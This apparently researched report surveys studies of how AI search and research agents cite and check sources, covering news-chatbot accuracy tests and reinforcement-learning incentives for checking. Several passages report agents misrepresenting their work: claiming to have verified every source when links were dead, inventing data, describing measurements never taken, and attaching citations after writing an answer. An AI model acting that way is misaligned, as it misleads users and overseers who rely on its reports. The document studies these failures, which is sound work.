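Using complete traces, Sakib and colleagues found that some web agents cited pages they had never opened. This is hard to detect without a trace, and users can't work it out from the ordinary search results either. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and collected the generated summaries, their citations and the first page of ordinary results. They found that 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear in those first-page results, so Google evidently chooses sources for the summaries differently from how it ranks links.

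Rao and colleagues suggest preventing invented links by allowing a system to link only to pages it visited during the run. This could remove much of the doubt about whether the system opened the pages it cites. But the software might have passed only a short extract of a page to the model, and the sentence next to the link could still contain something that the page doesn't.

### Pages that don't support the sentence

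Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested existence and support together. The researchers, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had agents built on 14 models write research reports. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their links. It then fetched the linked pages, and a language model judged whether each page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A fact failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain. These are six of the models:

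| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

GPT-5.4's links worked and nearly always led to a page about the right subject, but fewer than half of the pages supported the sentence that cited them. A user who clicks on a few links and only glances at the headlines would therefore greatly overestimate how often the sources support the text.

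The scoring was strict, though. A link at the end of a passage counted as the citation for every earlier sentence in it without its own link, so a model that puts its links at the ends of paragraphs could score lower than one that puts a link after every sentence. The judge also compared each sentence with one page at a time, so neither page would fully support a sentence that took the date from the museum's page and the tower's height from the authority's list. The researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters for the topic test, and if they did the same for the fact test, a date further down a long page would have counted as missing.

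The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper reports. The share of questions on which each model produced a usable report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 questions per model. Small differences between models therefore mean little.

In a further experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two of the agents could make. The cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with 2 calls, 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 80.0%, 74.4% and 57.9%. The links stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to track which page each fact came from. Longer searches may also lead agents to write more sentences that combine several pages, which the scoring penalizes. Under either explanation, a long search does not show that an agent has carefully matched its claims to its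 sources.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited nine public systems in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields, and scored the answers on eight measures. Three concern the text: whether it is one-sided, whether it is overconfident as well, and how much of it is relevant. The other five concern sources and citations, and they come from two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. In the citation grid, C(i, j) is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j* and 0 if it doesn't. In the support grid, S(i, j) is 1 if source *j* supports statement *i*. Then

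citation accuracy = Σ C(i, j) S(i, j) / Σ C(i, j)

citation thoroughness = Σ C(i, j) S(i, j) / Σ S(i, j).

Accuracy is the share of citations that lead to a supporting page. Thoroughness is the share of all the support in the listed sources that the citations point to. In this invented answer, three statements draw on three sources:

| Statement | Museum's page | Authority's list | Newspaper article |
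| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The light first shone in 1874. | Cited, supports | Supports | |
| The tower is 24 metres tall. | Cited | Supports | Supports |
| The last keeper left in 1983. | | | Cited |

Only one of the answer's three citations is accurate, so its accuracy is 33%. The grid contains four instances of support, and the answer accurately cites one, so its thoroughness is 25%. No source supports the statement about the keeper. The tower's height has good support, but not on the page the answer links to. The authority's list would be enough to support both of the other statements, but the answer never cites it. Two further measures detect this by counting the sources an answer lists but doesn't cite and the sources it needs.

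GPT-5's ordinary search had a citation accuracy of 31.4%, and no listed source supported 58.9% of its relevant statements. In its deep research mode, accuracy was 79.1% and the unsupported share was 12.5%, even though the answers were about four times as long. This seems to conflict with the finding that support falls as agents search more, but Onweller and colleagues varied the amount of searching within one design, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared products that may attach citations in different ways. A long report can evidently have well-supported citations if the system's designers put enough work into them.

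Long source lists can also mislead. YouChat's deep research mode listed 57.2 sources per answer, and its text never cited 66.3% of them.

Some of the *DeepTRACE* figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's deep research answers had about six citations each, and 58.0% of the citations were accurate. Yet 97.5% of the relevant statements in those answers had no support in any listed source. It seems both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge, a language model, had set aside as irrelevant. The model's judgments of support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62, where 1 would be perfect).

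The study of AI Overviews found fewer failures. The researchers divided the summaries into 98,020 claims, and about 11% either lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them, according to WashU. This doesn't show that Google's system is more careful, because the summaries are much shorter than the reports that Onweller and colleagues tested. The cited sites had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary results for the same searches, but the summaries still misrepresented some of those sites.

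### Links added after the answer

A cited page can support a sentence even if the system didn't use that page to write it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe several ways systems attach citations. In one, the model writes its answer from its parameters, and the software then searches for pages that match. In another, the model reads retrieved pages before it answers, but the citations come from a separate search afterwards, which may find different pages. Citations added after the answer is written can't show what shaped it. Many systems instead have the model write the citations along with the text. These may reflect what the model used, but they are not guaranteed to.

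Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited page, and the page both supports the statement and causally influenced it. If a model generates the date the light first shone, 1874, from its training data and then searches for a page with the same date, its citation is correct but not faithful. They call this post-rationalisation, and the finished text looks the same as it would with a faithful citation.

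To look for it, they tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. The model answered questions from real users and was given five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored it. They asked the question again and looked at the cases where the new answer repeated the phrase.

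The model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12%) when the passage was chosen at random. The rate was 57% when the model had earlier rated the passage as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the passage for something else. So the model often seems to have placed its citations by matching words.

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which overstates the result. The researchers tested only one model, and the 57% is a share of test cases they had set up to attract a bad citation. The experiment also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have learned the fact from a genuine passage and then added an unnecessary citation to the altered one.

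A more direct test is to change the fact on the cited page and see whether the answer changes with it. For the Carrow Point sentence, the page's influence would be

P(answer is 1874 | page gives 1874) − P(answer is 1874 | page gives 1876).

Suppose an agent answers 1874 in 19 of 20 runs with the original page and in 2 of 20 runs with the altered one. The influence is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the page largely determines the answer. If the agent still answers 1874 in 18 of 20 runs with the altered page, the influence is only 0.05.

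A low figure, however, could mean either that the agent ignored the page and answered from memory, or that it compared the altered page with the notice to sailors and rightly rejected 1876. The experimenter could distinguish these by changing the notice as well. A high figure isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the planted-source experiments, GPT-5.4 usually named the supplier that a false trade review recommended, so the review strongly influenced its answers. If GPT-5.4 had linked to the review, the citation would have been faithful, but the answer would still have been wrong.

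### Support and truth

The false review supports the wrong answer, so an audit that compared the answer only with its citation would pass it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to citation audits in general. A cited paper may be out of date, disputed or cherry-picked, and many claims in a research report have no citation because the agent put them together from several documents. *DeepTRACE* found evidence of cherry-picking in GPT-5's deep research mode. On debated issues, 54.7% of its answers gave arguments for only one side, and it could give one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. A system that finds accurate citations for whatever the question presupposes hasn't looked hard for evidence against it.

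Huang and colleagues instead judged claims from research reports against the wider scientific literature. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the others. Most of these were real sentences to which they had added an error, such as a reversed cause and effect.

Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In the finished test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contain an inserted error, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 84%. The specialists probably accepted many false claims, even though they knew the subject and had been told to expect hidden tests.

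The specialists did much better as auditors, with their accuracy rising to 90.9% over three further rounds. In these rounds, an AI agent gave its verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger evidence. According to the researchers' breakdown, the specialists corrected themselves after a right verdict from the agent on 22.4% of the hidden claims. They didn't simply defer to it, since they kept a right answer against a wrong verdict on 13.3% of the claims and gave up a right answer for a wrong one on 2.8%.

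Of the test-set claims without inserted errors, 27.0% were unsupported. The researchers chose important and risky claims, so the rate for all sentences in such reports is probably lower.

The results also show how well current models can check claims when told to. To check a claim, the researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and asks detailed questions of each. If the evidence isn't sufficient, it searches again. With GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of the claims correctly, while older fact-checking programs, which rely mainly on short extracts, got no more than 58.5%. With GPT-5, it reached 87.2%.

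This kind of checking costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 141.6 statements, so checking each statement separately would cost about $164 per answer. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, or about $30 per answer, but accuracy falls to 76.3%. A user who gets a long report for a small fee has little reason to assume that the system checked every sentence this way, however many links the report contains.

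### When a system reports that it has checked

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested research agents on a benchmark called FINDER in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* The study covered about 1,000 reports, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, and one system listed 24 references and stated that it had verified every source. Several of the links were dead, and others led to reviews where the task required original research. Opening the links would have revealed these problems, unless the dead ones still worked when the system wrote its report.

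Nearly 20% of the errors in the study were invented content that sounded plausible. One report gave a fund's annual return over 20 years as exactly 30.2%, although such data isn't public. When a system couldn't access a database it had planned to analyse, it filled the section with made-up material. A false report of checking may arise in the same way. If a careful report would normally include a statement about verification, a model can produce one whether or not it has verified anything. In 2023, ChatGPT similarly vouched for the court decisions it had invented.

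A system's statement that it verified its sources is weaker evidence the more often the system makes it without having checked. Suppose a hypothetical system checks its sources in 25% of its runs, and writes "all sources verified" in 90% of those runs and 60% of the others. The statement multiplies the odds of a real check by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability of one from 25% to only 33%. If the user's request demands a confirmation, the system may write one every time, and then the statement is no evidence of a check. A trace that shows the system reopening each reference after drafting its report would be much better evidence, because a system that didn't check would seldom produce one.

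The Decoder also reports that OpenAI has been experimenting with "confessions", separate notes in which a system admits that it made something up or was unsure. An admission is more believable than a reassurance if the system gains nothing by it. But a note with no admissions is only another claim that the system checked, and it also has to be compared with the trace.

Visible reasoning can help explain why an agent made a query, information that neither the answer nor the list of tool calls contains. Suppose the agent writes in its reasoning that the museum may have confused the start of building with the first light, and that the notice to sailors would settle the matter. If it then searches for the notice, the reasoning makes it more likely that the agent was testing the date rather than gathering background. If it makes no further query, it has described a check without carrying it out.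 Gemini 1.5 Pro did much the same in the block-measuring experiment, where it wrote about repeated measurements that it never took.

Even reasoning that fits the agent's actions may not have produced them. Wallat and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that models rely heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and produce it after the fact in others. A model might also compare two dates in its input without writing about the comparison. Visible reasoning is therefore most useful for deciding what to test next. If an agent writes that it dropped a date because of the notice to sailors, an experimenter can change the date in the notice and see whether the agent still drops it.

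## What tests of everyday chatbots reveal about checking

Testers often ask commercial chatbots about the news and grade the answers. One test in 2026 found that chatbots rejected most of the foreign propaganda put to them. Another found that 90% of their answers about the American midterm elections were flawed. Much of the difference comes from the tests' design, and even the good results don't show whether the chatbots checked anything.

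### Propaganda in the question

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. NPR, the American broadcaster, chose the stories with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. For each story they wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a leading one, such as "why did this happen?". In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the results from four search engines, along with the AI summaries that three of them showed.

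NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks. An answer counted as a debunk if it opened by contradicting the falsehood, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these was "muddled", and one that did none was a complete failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. For example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

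To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, even though a search page could pass with one good link that a user might never click. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than their ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, but Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

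### Ordinary questions about the news

In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI published a much larger test, in which it put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on subjects from foreign affairs to consumer advice. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. About 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

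Forum AI produced these grades with AI judges that it built and adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, its chief executive, Campbell Brown, complains that AI companies are grading their own homework. Forum AI's grader needs outside scrutiny too, and Anthropic asked to review the data. A grader that disagrees with experts 14% of the time could badly distort a low error rate such as ChatGPT's 9%, unless most of the disagreements were about political bias, which is harder to judge than whether a date is correct.

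If the grades are roughly right, citing good sources and giving accurate answers are only loosely related. Claude had the best average source quality, but 41% of its answers contained an error. In one, it attributed two quotations to a congressman who had died months earlier, although NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, yet it cited state-controlled media in 51% of its foreign-policy answers, more than any other chatbot. Citing such an outlet doesn't show that a chatbot accepted propaganda. Claude, for example, cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. The 35% figure measures which outlets the chatbots cited, not how often those outlets misled them.

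*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded the 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% and with accuracy in 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and no other chatbot exceeded 24%.

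The EBU was then looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

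The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible, so the study mostly shows how chatbots handle a publisher chosen for them. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini followed the instruction to use the broadcaster's material but presented a satirical radio segment as reporting. It also linked the segment to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

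For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scoring the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, several chatbots changed their answer about when England last won a major football trophy. On some days they said 2025, which is correct because the women's team won that year, and on others they said 2022. A chatbot that compared current sources each time should have answered 2025 every day.

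On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. In the EBU study, the German broadcaster DW found a similar mistake in an answer that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after he had left office. One of Gemini's errors had a different cause. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210. This was a reasonable way to work out the figure from evidence, but Gemini failed to account for the total including 1 August.

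### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the tests define failure differently. NPR's testers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, it added that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count answers like this as debunks. NewsGuard's regular audits class a false claim repeated with only a caveat as misinformation, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*. Forum AI would presumably have recorded a factual error, just as it would for a share price that was a few dollars out. Its 90% failure rate for election questions is so high partly because an answer failed if it had a factual error, a political slant or a poor source.

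The comparison matters as much. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, which makes Forum AI's 35% less alarming than it sounds by itself. Definitions and topics also change the figure. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of responses to questions about global conflicts.

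The age of a falsehood may matter most. NPR's false stories were up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had fact-checked each one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used falsehoods that nobody could have debunked, because the researchers had just invented them. They first asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, typically within 24 hours of publication, and four of the six got over 90% right. Then they changed one detail in some of the English questions. One altered question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had carried out, according to the Heritage Foundation, but the BBC had attributed the figure, 53%, to a different organisation.

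Accuracy had been between 88% and 96%, but it fell to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5, which was close to guessing. Suzgun and colleagues also recorded how often each chatbot noticed the false detail, which was 80% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 78% for Claude, 59% for Grok and 36% for GPT-5. These rates are better evidence about checking than the scores, because Claude often noticed the falsehood and still picked a wrong option, while Grok often got the answer right without noticing. The chatbots had no fact-check to copy, so to notice the false detail they had to compare the question with what they had found or remembered. Each chatbot answered only 100 such questions, and all four now have newer versions.

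The wording also made these questions hard, because each altered question took the false detail for granted, whereas only half of NPR's questions did. Suzgun and colleagues argue that chatbots tend to accept the user's version of events and then search for information that fits it.

### What can produce a good answer

All six chatbots rejected the story about the monastery. They may have compared sources, but it is also possible that a fact-check ranked first, that the correction was in their training data, or that their designers favour publishers that had reported the event correctly. Only comparing sources would be checking by the system, and the others are forms of incidental access. There is some evidence for each explanation.

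In NPR's test, ChatGPT gave one answer that looks like a comparison of sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The answer singles out a source and gives a reason to doubt it, but ChatGPT may have found that assessment in an article about the petition.

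The evidence is stronger that chatbots depend on what a search returns. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of the errors on their unaltered questions to retrieval, meaning that the chatbot found nothing useful or found a source on the right topic that gave different details. When it found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer. Three language models sorted the errors into types, and all three chose the same type for only 54.5% of them, so the exact share is uncertain.

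Ranking can also select the wrong evidence. A BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots answered instead from English shipping pages that ranked higher and gave 10–12%. For questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

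Models check claims much more accurately when they are given the right text. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the most relevant summaries from a database of fact-checks by PolitiFact, an American organisation. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. The models could evidently use a correction that somebody else had written. A chatbot gets much the same help when its search returns a fact-check as the top result.

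Corrections can also reach a chatbot through its training. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off search, the chatbots still got 51–61% of the American and Canadian questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. That day's events couldn't have been in their training data, but the data often included enough about the people and places for the chatbots to infer the answer.

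The publishers a chatbot cites depend partly on law and business. In the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened to sue companies that copy its pages without permission. Suzgun and colleagues think Grok's figure may reflect looser compliance with such restrictions rather than better searching. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC content in ChatGPT's answers about UK news and attributed this to licensing agreements. Claude's accuracy was still 90.4% and GPT-5's 85.0%, so both must have found many of the facts through other publishers.

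Some designers openly choose a chatbot's sources beforehand. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from a collection of its partners' articles. The project's engineers had to make the model rely on those articles instead of its general knowledge. NewsGuard sells a chatbot that answers news questions from about 12,000 sources its journalists have rated reliable, and it shares revenue with the publishers cited, according to Arab 48's *"نيوزغارد" تطلق في أوروبا روبوت دردشة للأخبار من مصادر موثوقة* (2026). This product gives NewsGuard a commercial interest in tests that show other chatbots repeating falsehoods, although NPR graded the answers in their joint experiment.

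A chatbot can also block a bad source without checking its claims. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, in March 2025, but then quoted the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. If Copilot had checked the claims themselves, it should have rejected them on either site. Companies can also correct individual answers once they hear of a problem. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Repeating a published test can therefore make a product look more careful than it is on new questions.

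### Asking before and after a fact-check

A tester who controlled the search results could tell these causes apart. Suppose that an old rumour claims a storm destroyed the Carrow Point lighthouse. A fact-checking site has debunked it, and the lighthouse authority's pages still list the light as working. A chatbot rejects the rumour. The table gives what should happen to that answer after each change, if only one cause were at work:

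| Change | It compared sources | The fact-check ranked first | Training data held the correction | Designers favour the fact-checking site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off search | Likely to fail | Likely to fail | Still right | Likely to fail |
| Remove the fact-check, keep the authority's pages | Still right | Likely to fail | Still right | Likely to fail |
| Move the fact-check to the bottom of the results | Still right | Likely to fail | Still right | Still right |
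| Put the fact-check's text on an unknown site | Still right | Still right | Still right | Likely to fail |

Outsiders can't make these changes to a commercial product, but a fact-checker can approximate the second by asking a chatbot the same question before and after publishing its article. Full Fact began doing this in February 2026 with ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Some entries cover several models. Full Fact doesn't give the number of correct answers, so the error rate is unknown.

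The answers before publication show what the models did without Full Fact's help. Many of the claims concerned fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files, so a model may not have been able to see the picture. But a careful system should then have replied that it couldn't tell. When asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Grok answered that it was real, Gemini 3.1 Pro that it showed the back of a bus, and ChatGPT that it showed a car boot sale.

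After publication, some answers improved. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected itself. Grok and one Gemini model rejected a fake image of burning ambulances and cited Full Fact's article. But on five of the 33 claims, at least one model was still wrong. For example, two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

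The corrections that cite Full Fact show that new evidence can change these models' answers, but a system that repeats the top search result would also have changed its answer. Grok's answers about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, suggest that a correction can be shallow. Before publication, Grok attributed an invented quotation to him. Afterwards, it dropped the quotation but claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

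Some answers might have changed without the fact-check, because other outlets had covered the story by then or because chatbots vary from day to day. A stronger version of the test would ask each question many times and include a control group of claims whose fact-checks the charity holds back for a week. Suppose that a chatbot's accuracy rises from 30% to 80% on the claims with published fact-checks, and from 30% to 40% on the others over the same days. The effect of publication is then

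(80 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 40 percentage points.

A large effect would mean that the chatbot relies heavily on fact-checkers. It would be better evidence of checking if the chatbot was right before the fact-checks were published, on claims that were too new for its training data and contradicted by evidence available online.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them later. The criticism of the models is fair. But Full Fact's articles were already online when Google ran its test, so the result can't show what Gemini would have answered before anyone had published a correction.

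## How training shapes searching and checking

Whether a chatbot looks for a published fact-check, or rechecks a doubtful page, depends largely on its training. Developers now often use reinforcement learning to teach research agents to search. The model attempts many questions, and training strengthens whatever it did in the runs that earned a reward. In the simplest design, the reward depends only on the final answer.

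### Scoring only the answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe this design in full. One training run goes as follows:

1. The software gives the model a question, with an instruction to reason first and to search if it lacks some knowledge.
2. When the model writes a query, the software pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages into the text.
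3. The model continues from the longer text. It can search again, up to a limit of four actions.
4. A program compares the final answer with the stored one. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that what it wrote in the better runs becomes more likely.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

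Here x is a question, y is a whole run that the model and the search engine produce together, and r is the reward. The first term is therefore the average reward. D measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model before training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Jin and colleagues tried two algorithms, one of which compares several runs on the same question. If two runs out of five are right, the average reward is 0.4, so the right runs are 0.6 above average and the wrong ones 0.4 below. Training then makes everything the model wrote in a right run more likely, including any pointless query, and makes a good query in a wrong run less likely.

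The algorithm leaves the retrieved passages out of the training update. Otherwise the model would learn to predict text it did not write, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. The passages still affect what the model writes next, so it can learn to respond to them. Leaving them out of the update raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 34.3% to 43.1% on seven question sets. The model also searched more often as training went on.

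The reward in this procedure doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *SOAR* (2026) points out that such a reward can't distinguish an answer based on evidence from one based on memory. The reward is also the same whether the agent checked a figure or copied it from the first page it found. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions the assumption that training for right answers also teaches effective searching.

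### When a check is worth its cost

The checker in the earlier example catches 80% of false results and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. If a share *q* of the top results are false, it outscores the repeater, which accepts them all, by 0.82*q* − 0.02, or 2.1 points when *q* is 5%. Suppose each check reduces the reward by 3 points because it takes time. When *q* is 5%, the checker is still more accurate, but the repeater gets more reward. The checker gets more reward only if 0.82*q* − 0.02 is greater than 0.03, which requires more than about 6.1% of the results to be false. Below that, training that found the policy with the highest reward would teach the agent not to check.

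These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real training run. They apply when the catch rate and the effort of checking are the same for every question, the agent checks always or never, and rejecting a falsehood earns the same reward as a right answer. Under an exact-match reward, the last condition is met only if the agent then finds the right answer. If it found the right answer after half of the falsehoods it caught, but never after wrongly rejecting a truth, the lead would shrink to 0.42q − 0.02, and checking wouldn't be worthwhile until about 11.9% of results were false.

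An agent that checks can do better if it chooses which results to check, instead of always or never checking. Suppose that all the false results are among the tenth that look doubtful, so that half of that tenth is false. Checking only those results gains 0.82 × 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.36 on each, or 3.6 points overall, while checking everything loses 0.9 points. Even a reward for answers alone can therefore favour checking the results most likely to be wrong, provided that the agent can tell which results are doubtful and has met enough false ones in training.

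Some developers reduce the reward when a run takes extra steps. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a research agent trained on outcome rewards, step *i* of a correct run with *T* steps receives r × γ^(T − i), where γ is less than 1. If γ were 0.95, the first step would receive about 0.90r in a three-step run and 0.86r in a four-step run. A check that only confirms a correct answer therefore lowers the reward, but one that corrects a wrong answer raises it a great deal, because wrong runs receive nothing. The discount hasn't obviously made the agent hasty, since it explores over 200 web addresses per task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes other designs, including IKEA, which gives a correct answer a smaller reward the more searches it took, and ReZero, which rewards retries.

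### What the agents learned

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested in *EchoSpec* whether agents trained this way follow repeated falsehoods. They added "echoes", paraphrased copies of one false claim, to the Wikipedia collection and left the passage with the right answer in place. Of the questions Search-R1 had answered correctly without echoes, it switched to the false answer on 48% with one echo and 66% with eight. With eight echoes, the rate for the model it was trained from was 61%.

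Yang and colleagues report mixed results on whether reinforcement learning amplifies deference, though they conclude that it does. An agent they trained themselves on exact matches deferred less often than the untrained model with one echo (35.2% against 41.9%) but more often with eight (67.7% against 58.8%). When they repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B, the trained agent deferred slightly less at every number of echoes.

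The evidence about when agents stop searching is clearer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question in the clean collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the echoes were true or false. An agent that was testing the claim should have searched more when the claim was false.

The experiment also supplies numbers for the earlier formula for d, the chance of giving the false answer. As before, r is the chance of finding a refutation, and δ₀ and δ₁ are the chances of giving the false answer without one and with one. If the passage with the right answer counts as the refutation, the figures with eight echoes are:

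| Agent | r | δ₀ | δ₁ | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Trained on exact matches | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Training made the agent more likely to find the passage, but also more likely to accept the echoed false answer when it failed to find the passage. Yang and colleagues infer that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. That inference is generous, because both agents gave the false answer about a third of the time even when the passage was in their input, and the questions on which they found it may have been easier.

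Part of the rise in δ₀ may come from agents no longer declining to answer. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence and told the model that it could abstain, the untrained model did so on 47% of questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, the abstention rate was between 3% and 14%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that language models are like students facing hard exam questions, because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. They want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because extra tests for invented answers would leave the main incentive in place.

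The scoring could, for example, subtract λ for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

The agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure when λ = 1, and if it is more than 75% sure when λ = 3. Raising λ makes a confident guess less attractive, but it gives the agent no information about where to look for better evidence.

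### Has cross-checking appeared without a direct reward?

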